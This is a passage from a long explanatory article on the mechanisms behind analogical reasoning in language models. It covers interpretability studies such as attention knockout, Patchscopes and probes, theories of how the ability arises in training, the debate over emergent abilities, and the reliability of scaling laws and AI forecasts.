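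McCoy and colleagues tested whether language models learn to use such a scheme without being designed to. They trained a formula of this kind to approximate a model's vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the model still gave the right answers. They did this with GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of sentence transformation. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

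They also edited the representations. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the answer changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average. The model therefore depends on something close to this structure, which a successful imitation alone would not have shown.

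A flexible enough formula might memorise each pair of word and role separately. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they trained the formula. It still reconstructed sentences containing those pairs better than chance for nearly all the models tested, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This would not be possible if the models stored each pair as an unrelated unit, the design Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised.

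The method required the researchers to propose the roles themselves, and a formula that works may contain distinctions that the model does not make. The method also does not explain how the model builds these vectors or how later layers use them. Yang and colleagues offer an answer to both questions, but only for a much simpler task.

### How far this is symbol processing

Both papers argue that a network's success does not show that symbols are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues see their result as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the models appear to solve the task by developing a form of symbol processing. The result also counts against the view that symbol processing must be innate, though transformers start with useful parts. Attention compares tokens by design, and its separation of keys from values allows one piece of information to point to another.

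It is less clear how exact the symbols are. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues thought it more likely that the model implements an approximate form of the three steps. McCoy and colleagues reach a similar view from different evidence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activation at the final full stop, and it recovered 71% of them exactly. When they gave it the output of their formula instead, it recovered 96%, even though the network had been trained only on real activations. They explain the difference by proposing that GPT-OSS has a noisy version of the structure that the formula represents cleanly. They favour "limitivism", Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them.

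The departures from exact symbols could be noise or could be useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest they might let a model combine strict rules with the looser regularities of ordinary language. They might also explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. These experiments don't directly support either idea.

Role-based representations also do not guarantee that a model can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position, and suggest that networks may form such representations only for combinations like those in their training data. If so, a model could have symbol-like mechanisms and still fail on a scrambled alphabet.

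The larger gap is between these tasks and the analogies that made the ability surprising. Wessel describes the ABA task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation. It involves one relation, sameness, and the answer is already in the prompt. The fortress story requires a solver to match causes that connect whole events, then describe a treatment that the story never mentions. In Gentner's terms, ABA has a first-order relation but no higher-order ones, so it can't test whether the model prefers a connected system of relations. The tasks given to GPT-OSS have more structure, but a short conventional program could solve all of them. No such program is known for matching the general in the fortress story to a doctor.

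## Where analogies succeed and fail inside a model

Unlike the random-token patterns, which contained their own answers, an analogy such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" requires facts from outside the prompt. Solving it requires identifying authorship as the relevant relation and then recalling who wrote *1984*. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) traced problems like this one through three open models (Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) to find where the models fail. All three are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can inspect them.

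### Choosing the problems

Lee and colleagues combined pairs from a large database into 50,000 analogies. They left out relations with several right answers, such as "interested in", and those whose answers change, such as "head of state". Then they applied two filters to each model:

- The model had to complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is" correctly. Otherwise, a wrong answer to the analogy might only reflect a missing fact.
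- The model had to fail when the prompt left out Jane Austen or the whole first pair. If "1984 is to" was enough to produce "George Orwell", the model did not need the analogy.

After filtering, 1,733 to 2,600 analogies remained for each model, and the models solved 43% to 57% of them. The second filter mostly removes problems that a model finds easy, so these are not success rates for ordinary analogies. For the experiments on information flow, the researchers sampled 500 solved and 500 failed analogies per model.

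### Blocking the paths between words

The model produces its answer at the last token, "to", and anything it uses from earlier words has to reach that token through attention. Attention knockout closes some of these paths to see which ones matter. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study how models recall facts. It adds one term to the formula for attention weights:

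wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Mᵢⱼ)

The attention mask entry Mᵢⱼ is normally zero when token j comes before token i. Setting it to −∞ makes the attention weight zero, so token i can no longer take information directly from token j in that layer. Since several layers may carry the same information, researchers usually block attention between the two tokens in a run of neighbouring layers. Lee and colleagues blocked a fifth of the layers at a time.

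Blocking the path from "Persuasion" had little effect, but the model could still be using the title, because "Jane Austen" comes later and may already contain the relevant information about it. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" noticeably lowered accuracy, mainly in the middle and upper layers. The effect of blocking "Jane Austen" appeared in slightly earlier layers.

Geva and colleagues had found a similar order for plain facts. In "Beats Music is owned by", information from the relation words reached the last token earlier than information about Beats Music did. No word in the analogy names the relation, so "Jane Austen" seems to convey it, as "is owned by" does in the plain sentence.

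In failed analogies, blocking the word "as" in the early to middle layers also often changed the model's answer, so Lee and colleagues suspected that something goes wrong where the model links the first pair to the second.

### Reading activations with Patchscopes

Knockout shows that information travels from a word, but not what the information is. For that, Lee and colleagues used a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, which has a language model describe an activation in words:

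1. Run the model on the analogy and copy the activation at one token, such as the end of "Jane Austen", from one layer.
2. Give the model a second prompt with examples that name relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of". This prompt ends with "Persuasion is to x".
3. Replace the activation at x with the copied one and let the model continue.
4. If it writes "author of", count the copied activation as carrying the relation.

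The test for facts about a term used a prompt with short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, again ending in x. The standard was lenient: the model's description counted as correct if it mentioned anything closely associated with the term in Wikipedia passages.

Facts about the second and third terms remained readable well into the upper half of the model, whether or not it solved the analogy. The relation was readable much less often when the model failed. In a typical failure, therefore, the model still has information about Jane Austen and *1984* but not about the relation between each book and its author.

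Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that, in this method, the layers after the patch can add information that the copied activation did not contain. In the test for the third term, the second prompt ended with "x is to George Orwell", so it included the answer. A model that recognised *1984* in the activation could have worked out "author of" by itself.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show that a description of a model's activations can reflect what the describing model knows instead of what the inspected model knows. They trained a model on facts about invented people, then had a copy without that training describe the trained model's activations. The copy got none of the facts right. When they reversed the roles, the Patchscopes method produced the "right" facts 24% to 50% of the time, although the inspected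 model had never learned them, so the facts evidently came from the describing model.

This makes it doubtful that the activation at "1984" contains the relation. The difference between successes and failures is less affected, because both groups went through the same prompts. However, Lee and colleagues sampled the two groups separately, so the failures may include more relations that are hard to name.

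### Finding a relation and applying it

A model could fail at an analogy because it never finds the relation in the first pair, or because it finds the relation but does not apply it to the third term. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish these two failures with two experiments on the relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

The researchers replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from a solved one. For example, if the model had succeeded with "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as Don Quixote is to", they could test "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as 1984 is to". For the analogies that still failed, they then copied the activation at the second term into the word "as", to help the relation reach the rest of the prompt.

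| Failures repaired | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, among the rest | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The first row suggests that roughly a third of failures began in the first pair. The failures that remained are more revealing. Because later words cannot affect the activations of earlier ones, everything up to "as" is identical in the *Don Quixote* prompt and the new *1984* prompt. If the model solves one and fails the other, the first pair cannot be any worse represented in the failure. The trouble must arise at the third term or later, even though the model can name the author of *1984* when asked directly. (A faint trace of the relation might still be enough for an easy third term and too little for a hard one.)

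Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is a separate obstacle for models, whereas people mainly struggle to find the relation and then apply it fairly easily. The patching result supports this conclusion, but the percentages are optimistic because the table reports only each model's best combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, which allows 1,600 combinations. The researchers also did not try copying in activations from an unrelated pair, which would have shown whether the relation itself made the difference.

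Patching may also help by giving the model more layers to work with. It worked best when the activation went into an early layer of "as", with most of the network still to run. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found something similar with questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Models often failed these even when they could name the performer (John Lennon) and his spouse (Yoko Ono) separately. When they failed, John Lennon generally became readable in later layers than when they succeeded. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, counting a failure as repaired if any combination of layers worked.

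Biran and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the first fact too late, when the remaining layers no longer store the second. The same could happen in an analogy if the relation reaches "1984" after the layers that store facts about authors. The model would then have worked out the relation, but too late to use it. A model that writes out intermediate steps could avoid this by naming the relation first.

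### Matching the parts of two stories

Word analogies carry over only one relation. To study mappings with more parts, Lee and colleagues used 360 story problems in which a model chooses between an analogous story and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source. Each problem appeared twice, with the choices in opposite orders, and the model had to choose correctly both times to solve it. Instruction-tuned versions of the models solved between 42% and 61% of the problems, compared with 25% for random guessing.

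The researchers wanted to know whether matching parts of two stories have similar activations. Let s₁ to sₘ be the activations of the tokens in the source story at one layer, and c₁ to cₙ those in a candidate story. Two tokens form a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token by cosine similarity. The Mutual Alignment Score is

MAS = (number of mutual best matches) / min(m, n)

Suppose the source contains "water", "flows" and "house", the candidate contains "air", "fills" and "lungs", and the similarities (invented here) are as follows:

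| | air | fills | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| flows | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| house | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, as are "house" and "lungs". "Flows" is closest to "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "flows" and "air" do not count as a match. The score is 2/3. If the similarity between "flows" and "fills" rose to 0.7, they would also match and the score would be 1.

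When Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers, but slightly better with the analogous story in the middle ones. Shared nouns should favour the distractor, so the result for correct answers suggests that the activations reflect more than vocabulary.

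The score is still a crude measure of mapping. It compares tokens one at a time and does not check whether the matches preserve the relations between tokens, which Gentner's theory requires. Matches between words such as "the" and "a" count as much as those between "house" and "lungs". The experiment also doesn't show that alignment causes correct answers, since easier stories could produce both alignment and correct answers.

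Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a second measure in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. They also divide analogy into aligning two structures and applying the mapping between them. They gave Gemma 2 models a prompt with two sets of invented items connected by the same relations, and added up the squared distances between the activations of corresponding items, Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖². In the later layers, this total fell as the probability of the right answer rose. They acknowledge that this evidence, too, is mainly correlational.

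Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish sources paired with their analogous stories from sources paired with distractors. In layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, the probes were right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But the distractors share nouns with the source, and the analogous stories mostly do not. A probe could therefore do well by detecting repeated nouns, without any information about the analogy.

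### What probes recover and what models answer

A probe that outperforms the model's own answers seems to reveal hidden knowledge. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap with two ranking tasks. The first is to rank proverb stories from ARN by how well they match the message of a source story. The second is to rank passages from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely they parallel a given phrase. For example, one sermon sets "satiety might thirst" beside "health might be wounded".

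They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the right candidates come before the wrong ones in every ranking. If a ranking has two right candidates, in first and fourth place, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
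| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the parallels in the sermons but cannot use them when prompted. Their data also fit a simpler explanation based on position. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98, better than the probe. Adding the activations to the distance brought no real improvement. The probe used activations from the whole sermon, which may reveal a passage's position, whereas the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. Much of the gap between the probe's 0.93 and the prompted models' 0.18 could therefore reflect access to position rather than hidden knowledge of rhetoric.

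On the stories, probing and prompting gave similar results, but probably because both worked poorly. When prompted, Llama ranked a right story above a wrong one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since succeeded by newer models, did far better on this harder task. Outsiders cannot probe GPT or Claude, so the comparison does not show what those models represent internally.

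A gap can also come from the last step of producing an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. An internal probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of comparisons, so the information seemed to be present in the model but not used in its answers.

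However, most of that information had reached the model's output. With forced yes-or-no answers, the model compares two logits:

answer "yes" if L(yes) − L(no) > 0

The difference between the model's "yes" and "no" logits was higher for valid conclusions in 89% of comparisons, but it was above zero for all conclusions, so the model always answered "yes". For example, if the difference is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model says "yes" to both. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than the ranking from the logits.

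Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from prompts without the premises, and it still ranked conclusions correctly 82% of the time. Some of the probe's success must therefore have come from how plausible a conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises.

Other gaps are harder to explain this way. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who leaves, although Mary is the nearer noun. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of such sentences, while a probe identified the right person every time. They compared the probabilities of two possible answers, so a habit of saying "yes" cannot explain the errors. But they tested only 24 sentences of this type, and the probe's score was the best result from many layers and combinations of tokens.

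*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports a similar gap for geometric relations. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer words narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the capabilities a request requires 94% of the time, compared with 68% when the model classified the requests itself, given four examples.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Like the concept vectors described earlier, that information may be clearly present but contribute little to the answers. Changing the activations is a better test. Lee and colleagues copied the second term's activation into "as" and showed that the model could use something in that activation to reach the right author. The equivalent test for stories would change which parts of two stories align and check whether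 the model then chooses the other story.

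## How the ability arises in training and why it is hard to forecast

A transformer's weights start as random numbers, so every mechanism described so far must have come from training. Developers choose the objective and supply the text, but they do not build in heads for roles or vectors for relations. Similarly, a book excerpt in Fortune (2026) explains that models begin with nothing like a dictionary and end up with a system for representing what words mean.

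### Why predicting text can reward analogy

For each token, the training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "A davenport is a type of furniture", and the word "davenport" has rarely appeared in training. The model might give "furniture" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. But if earlier training text described people sitting on davenports, as they do on sofas, and the model represents the two words similarly, it can use what it learned about sofas. It might then give "furniture" a probability of 0.5, which would cut the loss to 0.7.

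Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, so it favours weights that let the model apply what it has learned about one thing to similar things. A model can memorise a sentence it sees many times, but applying knowledge in this way also helps with sentences it has never seen. This explains why analogy would be useful to a network, but it isn't enough to predict whether training will produce it.

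### A theory of feature resemblance

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, worked out when training produces this kind of sharing in a simplified transformer. They define an analogical argument as follows: if two entities share some properties and one of them has a further property, the other probably has it too. One of their examples has these parts:

| Part | Statement | In symbols |
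|---|---|---|
| Similarity premise | A chair is used for resting | (a, r₁, b) |
| Similarity premise | A sofa is used for resting | (a′, r₁, b) |
| Attribution premise | A sofa is classified as furniture | (a′, r₂, c) |
| Conclusion | A chair is classified as furniture | (a, r₂, c) |

The model trains on the three premises and then has to produce the conclusion. The sofa is the source and the chair is the target. Xu and colleagues measure only whether the property transfers, not whether the conclusion is true. (Another of their examples gives feathers to the pika, which is really a small mammal.)

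Their main result concerns the value matrix V, which determines what information attention passes on about each entity. If the model trains on all the premises together, V maps the two entities to almost the same direction:

cos(Va, Va′) = (Va · Va′) / (‖Va‖ ‖Va′‖) ≈ 1

The model then gets every conclusion right.

A simplified version of the last step shows why. Let w be the weights that produce the score for "furniture". When the model trains on the sentence about the sofa, the update adds some multiple s of the sofa's vector to w:

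w → w + s·Va′

The score for calling a chair furniture is w · Va, so it rises by s(Va′ · Va). The chair's score rises by the same amount as the sofa's if the two vectors are the same, and not at all if they are at right angles.

The order of training also matters. If the model learns both similarity premises first and the attribution premise later, it again gets every conclusion right. If it first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are also for resting, it fits all three premises but reaches the right conclusion no more often than by guessing randomly among the possible answers. Nothing in the first phase connected the chair to the sofa, so V mapped them to vectors almost at right angles.

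The proof keeps V fixed during the second phase, which makes it hard for the model to recover. Experiments in which all the weights could change are therefore a better test. GPT-2 learned artificial tokens, and the other models learned sentences like those about the sofa:

| Model | All premises together | Attribution last | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
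| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Learning the similarity last was the worst order for every model. It hurt the Llama and Qwen models less, perhaps because their original training data already included text about chairs and sofas. The entities' features were also least similar when the similarity was learned last, though for Qwen3 8B this pattern was clear only after Xu and colleagues compared just the strongest fifth of certain activations.

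The same theory covers questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Going from A to B and then from B to C becomes an analogy if B is the source, but the model must also train on the apparently pointless statement that B is B. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of the combined questions correctly when its training included such statements, and none correctly when it didn't.

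The definition is looser than Gentner's, because a chair and a sofa share properties rather than a system of relations. Xu and colleagues point out that "A is to B as C is to D" also fits the definition if each pair counts as one entity. But the model would then need to represent each pair by its relation, and that is much of what an explanation of analogy must explain. The theory also concerns facts stored in a model's weights, whereas the fortress story and the tumour problem appear together in the prompt. The theory fits best with Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 had already linked compost heaps to bombs during training.

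### Small changes in training

Relations play a larger part in the experiments of Minegishi and colleagues, who trained small transformers from scratch on two sets of invented entities. The entities in one set had the same relations to each other as their counterparts in the other. Each model saw most of the counterpart pairs and had to infer the rest from the relations.

The model first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two together, and only later solved the analogies. By then it was using something close to the parallelogram rule, which adds one fixed vector to an entity to reach its counterpart.

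Whether the last stage arrived at all depended on details of the training:

- Weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, made the ability appear sooner in moderate amounts. A strong setting prevented it, although the model could still chain facts.
- With only 100 different relations in the data, the ability never appeared. In some runs with 1,000, it appeared and later vanished.
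- Models with activations of 64 numbers almost never learned the analogies. Those with 128 or 256 were more likely to, but those with 512 found it harder again.

Deeper models also did worse at first, but recovered when the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Larger models may therefore do worse because of their training settings rather than their size. Either way, someone who had trained only the smaller models with fixed settings would have forecast the largest model's performance poorly.

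### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Mechanisms can also form abruptly when a model trains on ordinary text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

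In models with more than one layer, this score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed about the same. For a large model, this window comes only 1% to 2% of the way through training. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability late in a text as early on.

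Induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, formed in the same window. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, a model was much better after the window at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. But it was worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

One-layer transformers cannot normally form induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much. When Olsson and colleagues let each token's key include information about the previous token, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, and with only about 15 snapshots per model, the timing is imprecise.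 Another development, such as a general ability to combine layers, could have caused both.

The suddenness probably comes from an induction head's dependence on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token. Neither head helps much with repeated text until the other exists. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time an induction head takes to emerge in a simplified model grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

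Abilities also arise partly by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on four tasks, including copying and completing patterns. Each ability appeared abruptly, at a point in training that varied with the random starting weights. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier and in more runs. Copying a trained model's attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model made the ability appear sooner, so learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

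These results concern simple copying and pattern completion. The symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found may form just as suddenly, but the researchers looked for them in fully trained models.

### Loss, scores and untested abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large models are predictable in one respect and unpredictable in others.

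The most predictable is the average loss on ordinary text. It follows scaling laws, which relate it to the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation. A simple version is

L(N) = (c/N)^a

where N is the number of weights and c and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If a were 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights would have about 79% of the loss (10^−0.1). Curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

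A score on a particular task is much harder to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights solved less than 1% of three-digit additions. The version with 13 billion solved 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, solved 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

Such changes barely affect the average loss because any one task makes up a tiny part of ordinary text. Suppose one token in a million depends on an analogy, and learning to solve analogies lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph.

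It is even harder to know whether a model has an ability that nobody has tested, because there are no scores from smaller models to extrapolate from. Ganguli and colleagues note that even a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do. They found, for example, that language models could serve as simple recommendation systems with almost no training for it. GPT-3's skill with digit matrices was likewise untested until Webb invented the problems. For the SAT analogies, by contrast, OpenAI could compare versions of the model and see that scores rose with size.

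### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. They sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, by whether accuracy followed this pattern. Analogical reasoning was among the task keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks, although some keywords covered as few as five tasks.

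Tasks close to analogy appeared in several of their groups:

| As models grew | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scores rose smoothly | Abstract narrative understanding; similarities |
| Scores rose above chance only with Google's PaLM models | Analogical similarity; metaphors; fables |
| No model beat chance | The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus |

Wei and colleagues suggested that tasks in the last group were prime candidates to emerge later. That was a good guess about ARC, since the best systems have now mostly solved its harder successor.

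They also described a failed forecast. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later did better than chance at this task once it had 540 billion weights, without a major change of design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If errors are independent,

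accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises steadily as the number of wrong tokens falls, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect. A model that gives a perfect answer 0.6% of the time has about a 55% chance of giving none on a test of 100 questions, so it would often seem to have no ability.

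Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The models improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and even the small models scored above chance when they used more test questions. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

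The formula p^L doesn't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single choice. For these, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. With this score, the jumps disappeared for one family of models.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. On a test with four options that are equally likely to be right, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75 (lower is better). Neither model has learned anything about the questions. The paper reports that some abilities appear only once the training loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. *Emergent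 Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also cites tasks that still show jumps under alternative scoring, including modular arithmetic.

Plotting more models can make a jump in ability look smoother, even when the scoring stays the same. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that early graphs sometimes had only five models spread over a huge range of sizes. With many more models, the same abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves. The paper's method also used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

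The scoring argument is therefore a good explanation of many reported jumps, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out emergent abilities. Strict scoring can also be the right choice. A letter-string answer with one wrong letter is usually wrong, so a user would see little benefit until the model got whole answers right.

A forecast can be poor even when the curve is smooth. If a researcher predicts that accuracy per token will be between 0.90 and 0.96, which is a narrow range, the share of perfect ten-token answers could still be anywhere from 35% to 66%.

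The psychologists were surprised that GPT-3 acquired skill at analogy at all, which the dispute also does not address. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes claims about sharp improvements from claims about abilities that nobody specifically trained for. Even if GPT-3's skill grew gradually, a theory that such networks could not acquire it would still have been wrong.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

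Developers would like to predict a large model's scores from smaller, cheaper models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined data from earlier studies and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law, even when the training data stayed the same. Some scores went up and down, some showed no trend and some jumped. A law that held in one experiment could also fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also describes the more encouraging finding that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design.

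Newer methods do better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict benchmark scores directly from the training budget. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tests, provided that the ratio of training tokens to weights stays the same. In its simplest form,

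−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants. If a tenfold increase in C halves the left side, accuracy goes from 25% to 50%, then to 71% and 84%. The logarithm also helps with the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because −ln(p^L) is just L times −ln p. The length of the answer then changes the scale of the curve but not its shape. The researchers checked their predictions on models with up to 17 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

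*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores of openly available models to predict how a new model's scores will develop, without assuming a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. A low average can still hide large errors on a few tasks, which may be the ones where scores jump. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) includes the amount of context in the prompt, because a model's score depends on context as well as training.

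Sudden abilities may be predictable if researchers know which mechanism to watch. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each model formed a head that records the previous token, and the time at which it formed almost perfectly predicted when induction would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977). The typical warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training run. A formula based on the models' shared settings would have predicted the same time for all of them.

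This method requires knowing in advance which mechanism an ability depends on. For abstract rules, Yang and colleagues identified the relevant heads in 2025, years after GPT-3 had solved digit matrices. All the methods that predict scores also need a test, so they can't reveal that a future model will have an ability nobody has thought to measure.

### How forecasts have turned out

People who forecast AI progress also combine trends with judgement. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with the results. The two percentages below are Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most:

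| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

The largest error concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, a distinction similar to that between recalling an analogy and finding one.

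Todd gives two other reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts split the difference between the old trend and the new one, which continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small. If a score is growing by a constant factor, the same amount of progress takes it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. (This can only hold while scores are low, since they cannot exceed 100%.)

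Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it described, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high, though the result could still fall within his range. Predictions of test scores and mathematics were mostly much too low, but the record as a whole does not support a simple rule such as doubling every forecast.

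### Why a score is a lower bound

A forecast can also look wrong because the score it is compared with does not reflect everything the model can do. Every score depends on the prompt, the tools available and how much reasoning the model does before it answers. If s(c) is the model's score under conditions c, then

best possible score = max s(c) ≥ s(c₀)

where c₀ is the set of conditions that the researchers happened to test. Trying more conditions can raise the best known score but never lower it.

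In examples from earlier sections, GPT-4 solved many more scrambled-alphabet problems when it could run code, and GPT-5.4 gained about ten percentage points when it reasoned for longer. In each case, the weights were the same or nearly the same, and a researcher who tested only the weaker setup would have underestimated the model.

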